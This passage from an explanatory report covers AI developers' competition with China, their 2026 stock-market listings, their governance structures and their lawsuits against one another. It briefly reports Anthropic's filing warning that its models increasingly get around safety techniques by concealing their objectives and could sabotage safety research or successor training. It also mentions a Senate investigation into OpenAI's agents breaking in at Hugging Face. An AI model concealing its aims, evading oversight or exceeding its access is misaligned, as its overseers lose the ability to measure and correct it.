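If American developers halted, Chinese developers probably wouldn't keep their pace. They would have no new American models to imitate, fewer published ideas to borrow and still too few advanced chips. Finding the next improvement is harder than reproducing one already shown to be possible. In cybersecurity, which matters more to armed forces than general test scores do, the Chinese lag was six to seven months. A long unilateral halt would still be a serious gamble, but a few more weeks of testing before release would not, especially since the developer could continue its research in the meantime. The government, which warns against slowing down, itself made Fable 5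 unavailable for nineteen days, and this had no visible effect on the American lead.

Beijing is less clearly in the same race. Its 2017 plan aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and state investors are now putting money into DeepSeek. Yet much of Chinese policy aims at using AI rather than building the most powerful model. A plan from August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. Wang describes the goals of state funding as adoption at home and exports abroad, as with electric vehicles. The national AI investment fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for the whole industry, from chips to robots, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

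Chinese companies may race even if their government doesn't. Liang has said that DeepSeek's goal is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, and Moonshot needs strong results before its stock-market listing. Beijing could also change its mind, particularly if it believes Washington is trying to win outright. Fudan University's *The IPO Race Among Three AI Giants* (2026) already describes the United States as "systematically constructing AI dominance" and expects listings to draw American developers further into defence work. Both sides say they are responding to a race, but their fear of each other could create it, as with the missile race of the 1950s.

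Competition with China is a good reason to protect model weights from theft and to avoid pausing alone for a year, but a weak reason to skip precautions that take weeks. American developers have closer rivals at home, so one that skips a month of testing is more likely to overtake another American company than to prevent a Chinese company from overtaking it.

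## What changes when a developer sells shares to the public?

A developer that needs more money than private investors will provide can hold an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Zhipu and MiniMax did so in Hong Kong in January 2026, SpaceX and Anthropic followed in the United States, and OpenAI plans to. After an IPO, anyone can buy or sell part of the company at a price everyone can see. A listing changes several things at once, and some of these changes make it easier for a developer to wait, although many people expect shareholders to make it hurry.

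### What a listing brings

The most obvious change is that the developer has more cash. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that it will keep about $117 billion from its IPO and a concurrent private share sale. Cash pushes a developer to move faster because it buys compute, but it also lets the developer afford delays. In the earlier example of a model held back for three months on rented SpaceX chips, the highest estimate of the cost was $6.5 billion, less than 6% of that $117 billion.

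Listed shares are also useful as payment. Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, whereas listed shares are easy to sell once any initial restrictions end. This helps a developer hire researchers and buy start-ups, which saves time. The effect on the developer's caution is less clear. Employees who have become rich can afford to resign over a release that seems dangerous, but those who still hold many shares lose money if their protest succeeds.

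Disclosure rules for listed companies mostly favour caution, because they make a costly accident or lawsuit harder to hide. In America, these companies must publish audited accounts every year and results every quarter, and must report certain major events within days. But competitors can read the same documents and learn how much compute a company has ordered and when it will arrive.

Quarterly results, by contrast, put pressure on a developer not to hold back a model. Anthropic's offer price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. If holding back a model led investors to value the company 5% lower, shareholders would lose $75 billion on paper, over eleven times the highest estimate of what the delay itself would cost. The company would not lose that money, because investors now trade mostly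 with one another, and as Zinner notes, those trades don't change what Anthropic raised. But a low share price hurts a company when it next sells shares or pays employees in them. The pressure is therefore strongest on a developer that expects to need more money soon.

Finally, shareholders can sue. People who bought shares in an offering can claim damages if the registration document misstated or left out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Those who buy later can also sue over misleading statements, but they have to show intent or recklessness. A developer that promises to test its models in a certain way, skips the tests and then has an accident gives investors a strong case. The risk of being sued should encourage developers to keep their safety promises, but it also encourages them to make vaguer promises.

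### Three companies, three decisions

SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, paying with its own shares, and listed in June. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts the listing as the first of three very large AI offerings. SpaceX also bought Cursor, a coding tool, which put it in direct competition for programmers' business with Anthropic, its largest compute customer.

Anthropic submitted a draft of its S-1 on June 1. US rules let a company do this confidentially, so that the regulator can review the document before investors and competitors see it. Anthropic (2026) said the filing gave it "the option to go public". Reuters obtained a copy in September, and Anthropic published the S-1 on October 26. Its shares began trading on November 19, after it sold about $81 billion of them at $83 each in the largest IPO on record.

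Some of Anthropic's suppliers also bought shares. Google paid about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Anthropic could already request up to $20 billion in further financing from Google if it met certain conditions, and Google's purchase reduced that to $10 billion. Google's part of the $117 billion was therefore money it had already promised, but Anthropic now has it without having to meet the conditions first.

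The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17% on the first day of trading. On the second, they fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, and by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Forlini. A company's prospects rarely change that much in two weeks, so Anthropic's managers would be unwise to treat each price movement as evidence of whether their last decision was good.

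OpenAI also filed confidentially in June but has put off its IPO until 2027, so it has faced the regulator's questions but not public scrutiny.

### Why did OpenAI wait?

Press reports in June said OpenAI might delay its IPO because of its doubts about the valuation it could get and the volatile trading in SpaceX's new shares. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a different reason, telling *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) quotes him as happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

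| | Valuation and markets | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the reason, and when | Press reports, June | Altman, on the record, September |
| What was happening then | SpaceX's shares were volatile after its listing | An Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about reckless development |
| Later events that fit | OpenAI cut its private funding target and its asking valuation | Altman and other chief executives backed calls for a slowdown |
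| Later events that don't fit | OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly when Altman ruled out 2026 | OpenAI went on releasing flagship models, and Anthropic listed anyway |

The financial explanation came first and fits more of what OpenAI did afterwards. A company that struggles to raise $20 billion privately would probably have struggled to raise several times as much from the public. But most of the autumn's bad news came after Altman had spoken, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. In mid-September GPT-6 was selling well, and OpenAI may have thought it could get a good price for its shares.

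Altman didn't explain why a private company could do safety work better, or what work had to be finished before OpenAI could list. He said the timing depended on "what the moment is like in society with this technology". In *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, Garfinkle (2026) considers the safety fears valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, and many would like a chance to sell.

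The two explanations also overlap. By September, the Senate was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. An S-1 published that month would have had to describe the investigation to a nervous public. Safety problems can delay a listing by making the shares harder to sell and the company easier to sue, even if nobody inside it wants to slow down. Valuation probably explains the first delay, and the alarm in September gave OpenAI another reason to wait. There is no sign that staying private has slowed its model development.

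### Does listing first win the contest for compute?

The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that when Anthropic filed in June, some analysts argued that going first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two huge AI offerings at once. Much of what has happened since supports them. Anthropic raised $117 billion while OpenAI struggled to finish a $20 billion round. Together with what it held before the listing, this gives Anthropic almost $250 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with a reported $130 billion for OpenAI.

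A listed company can also go back to investors for more money, as Zhipu and MiniMax both did within seven months. In October, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* appeared beside a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI. Very few private companies could hope to raise that much.

Axios took the opposite view in June, advising readers not to pay too much attention to the order. It argued that Wall Street already knew both companies, and that OpenAI would probably have published its own S-1 by the time Anthropic set its price, so investors could compare the two. OpenAI didn't publish one, so investors couldn't make that comparison.

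SpaceX is better evidence against the claim. It listed five months before Anthropic, but it rents much of its compute to one of the leading developers instead of using it all to overtake them. Raising money first did not give SpaceX a leading model or enough customers to fill its data centres.

Anthropic also signed contracts for about $900 billion of compute before it sold any shares to the public. Its suppliers may have been counting on the IPO, but they evidently didn't require the money first. The $117 billion would cover only 13% of those commitments, or about twenty months of payments at the rate due over the next year. After that, Anthropic will again depend on revenue from its customers.

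Whether the advantage lasts depends mainly on the supply of compute. If chips and electricity are scarce, the first company with cash can reserve them for years and leave little for later buyers. If suppliers have idle servers, as some reportedly did by December, OpenAI can catch up soon after it raises the money. An advantage of about a year seems more likely than a permanent one, but even a year could be decisive if AI systems begin to do most of the research that improves them.

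### What Anthropic told its investors

Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 closely, says that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the racing models, a developer with those expectations has the most reason to hurry.

Anthropic says it must automate its research to survive, but it also lists this plan among the dangers and says automation could make the results harder to check. Nolan quotes the company's statement that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If those models are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer didn't intend, they could undermine that research or introduce faults into the training of their successors. Anthropic adds that its models have become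 better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

It also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. The whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the cost of a disaster, which weakens the deterrent effect of liability.

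Investors usually discount such warnings because companies have a legal reason to include every danger they can think of. Shareholders can sue over one that was left out. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* shows how long the warnings can be. A warning about extinction protects Anthropic in court whether or not its managers worry about it. The statements about strategy are more informative, because telling investors that its success depends on automating AI research gives a company little legal protection and attracts criticism.

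Anthropic's IPO filing mainly discusses the political risks of its safety positions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". The dispute with the Pentagon shows that this risk is real. Anthropic says less about the commercial cost of caution, such as sales lost to longer testing. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, because it wants investors to see an ordinary company with an unusually large mission.

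Anthropic is the clearest about whether it would slow down alone. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September, six weeks before the company published its S-1. Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other developers do, but will adopt the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does. This is consistent with what Amodei had proposed. It also means that investors bought shares in a company that does not intend to fall behind.

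### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to raise money from shareholders without giving them control. It has five classes of shares, which it describes on the first pages of its S-1.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
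| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors. The founders' single Class F share gives them a majority in the election of the other three and in most other shareholder votes. An investor who bought every Class A share would therefore have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. If the founders can't agree, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report.

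The trust has four of the board's seven seats, but it doesn't fully control one of them, held by the "designated" director. If the trust names a new designated director, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. In a serious dispute, the trust can therefore count on three seats and the founders on three, and the employees may decide who fills the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes from this that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them.

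Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, one of its founders and Dario Amodei's sister, also sits on that committee. Stock-exchange rules normally require the members of such a committee to be independent directors, but exempt a company whose board someone else controls. KSL explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the trust has the power to choose most of its board, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to appoint her.

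The founders lose their extra votes once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, according to *Fortune*. The board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor would need at least two elections to replace most of it, even if the trust were not in the way. Most large American companies have abandoned this system because it protects managers from shareholders, and Anthropic wants it for the same reason.

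### What the trust and the founders can resist

Together these rules should stop shareholders from replacing the managers, selling the company to a rival or forcing it to release a model. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes that Anthropic warns investors about these limits. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds some legal protection, because a shareholder can't win a lawsuit merely by showing that a delay cost money.

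The law also lets shareholders sue if directors neglect the public purpose. Investors in a listed company need to own only $2 million of its shares between them to sue, or about 24,000 of Anthropic's shares at the offer price. An investor who thinks the company is reckless could use this rule as easily as one who thinks it is too slow. But courts give directors wide discretion, and members of the public without shares can't sue under this rule.

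Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic. Anthropic was valued at 22 times its revenue, so the discount can't have been large. Investors either expect the company's caution to cost them little or think customers will pay for it.

Critics doubt that the trust would act when it mattered. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders helped choose the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. The four current members are known for their work in global health, central banking, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. But a trustee can learn about AI,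 and a former central banker may find it easier than most people to resist investors who want quick growth.

Outsiders also know little about the rules that govern the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the trust opaque. A few weeks before the S-1 came out, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, pointed out that the trust agreement was not public and guessed that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Outsiders also have little record by which to judge the trust. Ewan Kingston, who teaches business ethics, notes that its appointees became a majority of the board only in April 2026.

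It is also unclear who can stop a dangerous release. Frazier found no explicit rule in the S-1 giving the board that decision. The trust can replace directors, but that takes time, and a new model may lead for only a few weeks.

Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model. Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

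OpenAI has also shown that a formal power may have little effect in practice. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the company, and four days later Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. A later review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, so nobody knows whether employees would have defended him as firmly in a dispute over a dangerous model. But many of them stood to gain from a share sale being arranged at the time. Anthropic's employees also own shares, and they may one day cast the deciding vote on a director.

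The larger weakness is that these rules guard only against pressure from shareholders. Shareholders can't order Anthropic to hurry, but the founders have told them that the company will lose if it doesn't automate AI research before its rivals. The founders' 50.1% vote lets them act on that belief without interference, though it would equally protect a decision to slow down.

### One founder at SpaceX

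Elon Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes before the merger with xAI, according to filings with the US communications regulator, and he remained in control after the listing. SpaceX has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so no separate body has the job of opposing him on behalf of the public.

SpaceX is also incorporated in Texas, where a 2025 law lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must own before they can sue its directors on the company's behalf. A 3% stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be $30 billion of shares, whereas $2 million can be enough at Anthropic.

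Musk would have the least reason to rush if shareholder pressure were the main cause of haste. He could let Grok lag behind its competitors for years, since rockets and satellites support the share price. He could also rush out a model that his own engineers considered unsafe, and investors would find out too late to stop him. Anthropic's founders face at least some risk that the trust or their employees will object. Protection from shareholders makes a company more dependent on its founders' judgement, which could make it more or less safe.

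### What happened to other companies that listed

It is hard to tell whether going public changes how companies innovate by comparing them before and after an IPO. A company often lists just after a breakthrough, so its next inventions are likely to be less impressive anyway. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared American companies that completed an IPO between 1985 and 2003 with others that filed for one and then withdrew. Weaker companies may be more likely to withdraw, so Bernstein used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each filing. A fall in the whole market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with the quality of its research.

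In the five years after listing, the companies produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but later inventors cited those patents about 40% less, a sign that the work was less original. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies made up for some of this by hiring new people and buying other companies' inventions. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor fits that pattern, though one purchase isn't enough to prove it.

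*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) looks at spending instead of patents. It compares listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their assets and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The difference was greatest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, which suggests that managers of listed companies cut useful spending to make the current quarter look better.

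Neither result applies easily to frontier AI. The private companies in the second study were mostly ordinary firms that could pay for their projects without selling shares to the public. Natural gas may be a closer comparison, because each project needs a lot of money. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (Gilje and Taillard, 2016) examined about 75,000 American gas projects and found the opposite. When expensive new opportunities appeared, private companies sold the projects to listed companies, which could raise the money, instead of drilling more themselves. AI developers need far more capital than gas drillers, so a listing is more likely to increase their spending than to reduce it, at least while investors remain enthusiastic.

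Founder control should weaken the short-term pressure further. Bernstein found a smaller decline in originality where managers' jobs were more secure, and few managers are as secure as Musk or the Amodeis. But researchers can still leave once their shares make them rich. If they leave as Bernstein observed, a developer could lose its safety researchers as well as the people who make models more capable.

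Short-term pressure can also lead AI developers to spend more. In the study by Asker and colleagues, managers pleased investors by spending less. Investors in Anthropic have so far paid for growth, so the company can please them by releasing models quickly and buying more compute. If they began to care more about profits, the same pressure would favour cuts, and research that earns nothing soon, including much safety research, would be easy to cut.

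In October 2022, Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in one day after it forecast higher spending. Mark Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders could not remove him. Two weeks after the fall, he cut 11,000 jobs but kept spending heavily on virtual reality, the project that investors disliked most. That division's operating loss rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023.

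## What have developers' lawsuits against one another changed?

Shareholders have little power over a founder like Musk or Zuckerberg, but competitors can try to slow a developer down in court. A lawsuit can hurt a rival even if the suit fails. In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Before the trial, in a stage called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and some of this material becomes public. Executives lose working days to preparing and testifying. If the suit disputes who may own or control the company, investors may wait or ask for better terms. A suit over stolen secrets can make a developer afraid to hire its competitors' engineers.

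Plaintiffs bear many of these costs too. Even so, Musk or his companies have brought three of the four largest cases, and OpenAI is a defendant in all four.

| Case | Filed | Main accusation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk v. OpenAI | March 2024, again in August 2024 | OpenAI's leaders turned a charity into a business for their own gain | Dismissed in May 2026 because Musk sued too late |
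| X Corp and xAI v. Apple and OpenAI | August 2025 | ChatGPT's place on the iPhone shuts out other chatbots | Apple settled in September 2026, OpenAI did not |
| xAI v. OpenAI | September 2025 | OpenAI got xAI's secrets by hiring its engineers | Dismissed in June 2026, xAI is appealing |
| Apple v. OpenAI | July 2026 | OpenAI used former Apple staff to get hardware secrets | Undecided, OpenAI has countersued |

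### Musk's case against OpenAI

Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Musk gave it $38 million in its first years, according to The Washington Times (2026), though The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the figure at about $44 million. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and training models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019, a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Microsoft became its largest backer.

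Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in March 2024. He dropped that suit and brought a new one in federal court a few months later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026). Two claims against Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went to a jury. Musk accused them of breach of charitable trust (using money given to a charity for some other purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else), and accused Microsoft of helping them. He sought $150 billion and tried to stop OpenAI from restructuring its business.

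OpenAI answered that a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough money to build advanced AI. It also argued that Musk himself had supported commercial structures while he was at OpenAI (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that Musk sued only after he had started a competing company, xAI. They accused him of trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival AI business, and argued that this gave him "unclean hands", meaning that a court should not help someone who has behaved badly in the same matter. Blocking OpenAI's restructuring would have helped xAI by making it harder for OpenAI to raise money. But Musk's self-interest doesn't make his claims false, and two state attorneys general, who had no AI company to protect, also pressed OpenAI to change its plans.

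### The conversion and its conditions

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The campaign group Not For Private Gain describes the nonprofit's role under this plan as philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the conversion until the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 because he had not met the high standard for such an order, but she offered him an early trial.

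The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had more influence over the plan than Musk did. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general, began her review in October 2024. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, prompted OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, a decision it announced in May 2025. A group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta in April to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told him the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

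On October 28, 2025, Jennings announced that she would not object to the conversion, in return for several commitments:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee remains part of the nonprofit and keeps the power to halt a release.
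- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but may not be a member of it. Within a year, at least one other director of the nonprofit must also stay off the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes in its governance.

The rule about safety questions is stricter than the ordinary law for public benefit corporations. An OpenAI director who votes to delay a dangerous model doesn't have to justify the lost revenue. But the rule only matters if the nonprofit is willing to use its powers. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports similar doubts among experts and advocates, who saw many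 ways for the company to end up in charge. The nonprofit holds only about 26% of the shares, so its control depends on its right to appoint directors.

### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI had a financial reason to finish the conversion quickly. On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* sets out a first payment of $10 billion and a second of up to $30 billion. OpenAI would get the full second payment only if, by the end of 2025 or in some circumstances by early 2026, it changed how its investors shared profits.

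Reports differ on what missing the deadline would have cost. According to Fortune (2025), SoftBank could have cut its own contribution from $30 billion to $20 billion, and OpenAI could have looked for other investors to make up the difference. The Decoder (2025) reported that the whole investment could have shrunk to $20 billion.

Musk came closest to changing OpenAI's position when he asked for an injunction against its conversion. An order lasting until the verdict would have delayed the conversion until May 2026 and put $10 billion to $20 billion at risk, compared with OpenAI's revenue of about $13 billion for all of 2025. However, SoftBank signed its agreement about four weeks after the judge refused the injunction, and it might have set a later deadline or offered less money from the start if she had granted it.

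The deadline probably also gave the attorneys general more bargaining power. OpenAI could have fought their conditions in court, but it might have lost billions of dollars of investment while waiting for a decision.

SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* shows that SoftBank made its last payment on December 26, 2025, which brought its stake to about 11%. In February 2026, two months before the trial, SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion more as part of the round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Musk's claim equaled about 18% of that valuation. If investors had given him a 10% chance of winning the full amount from OpenAI, the claim should have lowered the valuation by about $15 billion, or less than 2%. An order undoing the conversion would have been more serious, but the risk of one evidently didn't keep investors away.

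### Why the jury rejected Musk's claims

The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk's lawyer told jurors that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity". OpenAI's lawyer said that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI". Over three weeks, the jury heard about OpenAI's early days, the board's attempt to fire Altman in 2023 and Brockman's personal journal.

The jury decided the case on timing, not on this evidence about OpenAI's conduct. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form, which was whether Musk had sued in time. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors agreed that he had not.

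Musk had three years to sue. He filed the federal suit on August 5, 2024, and the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021 (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). Musk argued that he discovered the alleged wrongdoing later and that the three years should run from then. But OpenAI had announced both its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, which probably made this argument hard to accept.

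The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day. Michigan Public (2026) reports that she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not decide OpenAI's unclean hands argument or the claim against Microsoft.

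Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal might be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's finding about what someone knew and when.

### What the suit cost OpenAI

Musk's suit does not seem to have delayed the conversion much, if at all. Jennings says she began her review because of news about OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI completed the conversion six months before the trial. Musk may still have influenced the terms. OpenAI knew it would have to defend its structure to a jury, which would have been harder if it had removed the nonprofit's control altogether.

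OpenAI has not published its legal costs. Even a bill of $100 million would be less than one day's revenue at its current annualised rate. The trial took up much of Altman's and Brockman's time, but few of the people who train OpenAI's models had to take part.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its IPO within weeks of the verdict. It may have waited for the result because a $150 billion claim would have worried potential investors. If so, the delay made little difference, since OpenAI later postponed the IPO until 2027. The trial's public record probably does the company more lasting harm, because regulators and future plaintiffs can read sworn testimony about how OpenAI's leaders treated one another and what they wanted from the company.

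### Can a developer hire its rivals' engineers?

Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after they leave. An engineer in San Francisco can therefore resign from xAI on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff to stay out of the industry for up to a year. At the current pace of progress, much of what those employees know will be out of date when they return.

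The ban is one reason developers' leads are so short, which adds to the pressure to hurry. But engineers who change jobs also take knowledge of safety methods with them.

Without non-competes, developers have to rely mainly on trade-secret law. An employer that sues a former engineer's new company under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has to prove three things:

1. The information was valuable because competitors didn't know it, and the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret.
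2. The new company acquired, disclosed or used the information. It isn't enough that the engineer took it.
3. The new company knew, or had reason to know, that the information was a trade secret and that the engineer had obtained or revealed it improperly.

The act also prevents judges from blocking someone's new job merely because of what that person knows. Engineers can therefore take their general skill and experience to any employer, but they can't take their old employer's files or reveal a secret training method from memory.

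### Why xAI lost its trade-secret case

xAI said that engineers who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code for Grok. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case in February 2026, writing that the complaint described the conduct of eight former employees but not "any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026). She let xAI try again.

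The new complaint focused on Xuechen Li, a senior engineer who had worked on reinforcement learning for Grok 4. While recruiting him, OpenAI had asked him to give a presentation about a past project. According to xAI, his slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had worked best and the problems it had run into. The first page was marked "confidential material".

Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, dismissed this version on June 15 in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. xAI argued that OpenAI had encouraged Li to reveal secrets. Lin answered that employers routinely ask candidates about their work, and that xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI had asked for anything secret. If a question about past work were enough, employers could be sued whenever they interviewed someone.

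xAI also argued that OpenAI's engineers must have recognised the secrets when they heard them. Lin found that the complaint didn't support this. xAI had not alleged that Li actually showed the slides, and it was unclear how much detail they contained. The word "confidential" might have referred to Li's own agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment private. It also might have described information that was sensitive but not a trade secret. Even if OpenAI's engineers had known, Lin wrote, merely hearing a secret is not the same as acquiring it, because acquisition requires some active conduct.

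The ruling protects ordinary hiring, but it may also reward employers for not asking where a candidate's knowledge came from. It also leaves plaintiffs in a difficult position. The best evidence of what OpenAI knew would be inside OpenAI, and xAI could not get it through discovery in this case until its complaint was strong enough to proceed. xAI wanted to wait for evidence from other litigation, but Lin replied that it should have finished investigating before it sued.

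A stronger complaint might still have failed later. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* asks how anyone could show that a particular stolen file or method had shaped a frontier model. Suppose an engineer tells new colleagues that a training method doesn't work. They skip the experiment and save a month, but the finished model contains no trace of the advice.

xAI did better against Li himself. In a separate case, a judge found that its trade-secret claim against him was likely to succeed and granted a temporary restraining order, as Beck Reed Riden also reports. So far, the legal risk of changing employers seems to fall more on the engineer than on the company that does the hiring.

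On July 13, xAI gave notice that it would appeal. Hours later, OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal expenses (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*), about what OpenAI earns in revenue every ten minutes.

### Apple's stronger position

Three days before that request, Apple sued OpenAI, two former Apple employees, and io Products, a hardware start-up that OpenAI had bought. Apple alleges that OpenAI and the former employees took trade secrets to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that the complaint had merit.

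Apple may get the kind of evidence that xAI lacked. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants agreed to a forensic inspection, in which specialists search computers and accounts for copied files. The case also involves Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who spent 24 years at the company and now leads OpenAI's hardware work. Courts can often hold a company responsible for what its senior managers know and do at work, so Apple may find it easier than xAI did to connect any theft to OpenAI itself.

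OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. In October it told the court that a former employee had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. OpenAI countersued in late November. AppleInsider's *OpenAI counter-sues Apple over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses Apple of targeting suppliers that work with both companies. No court has ruled on either side's accusations.

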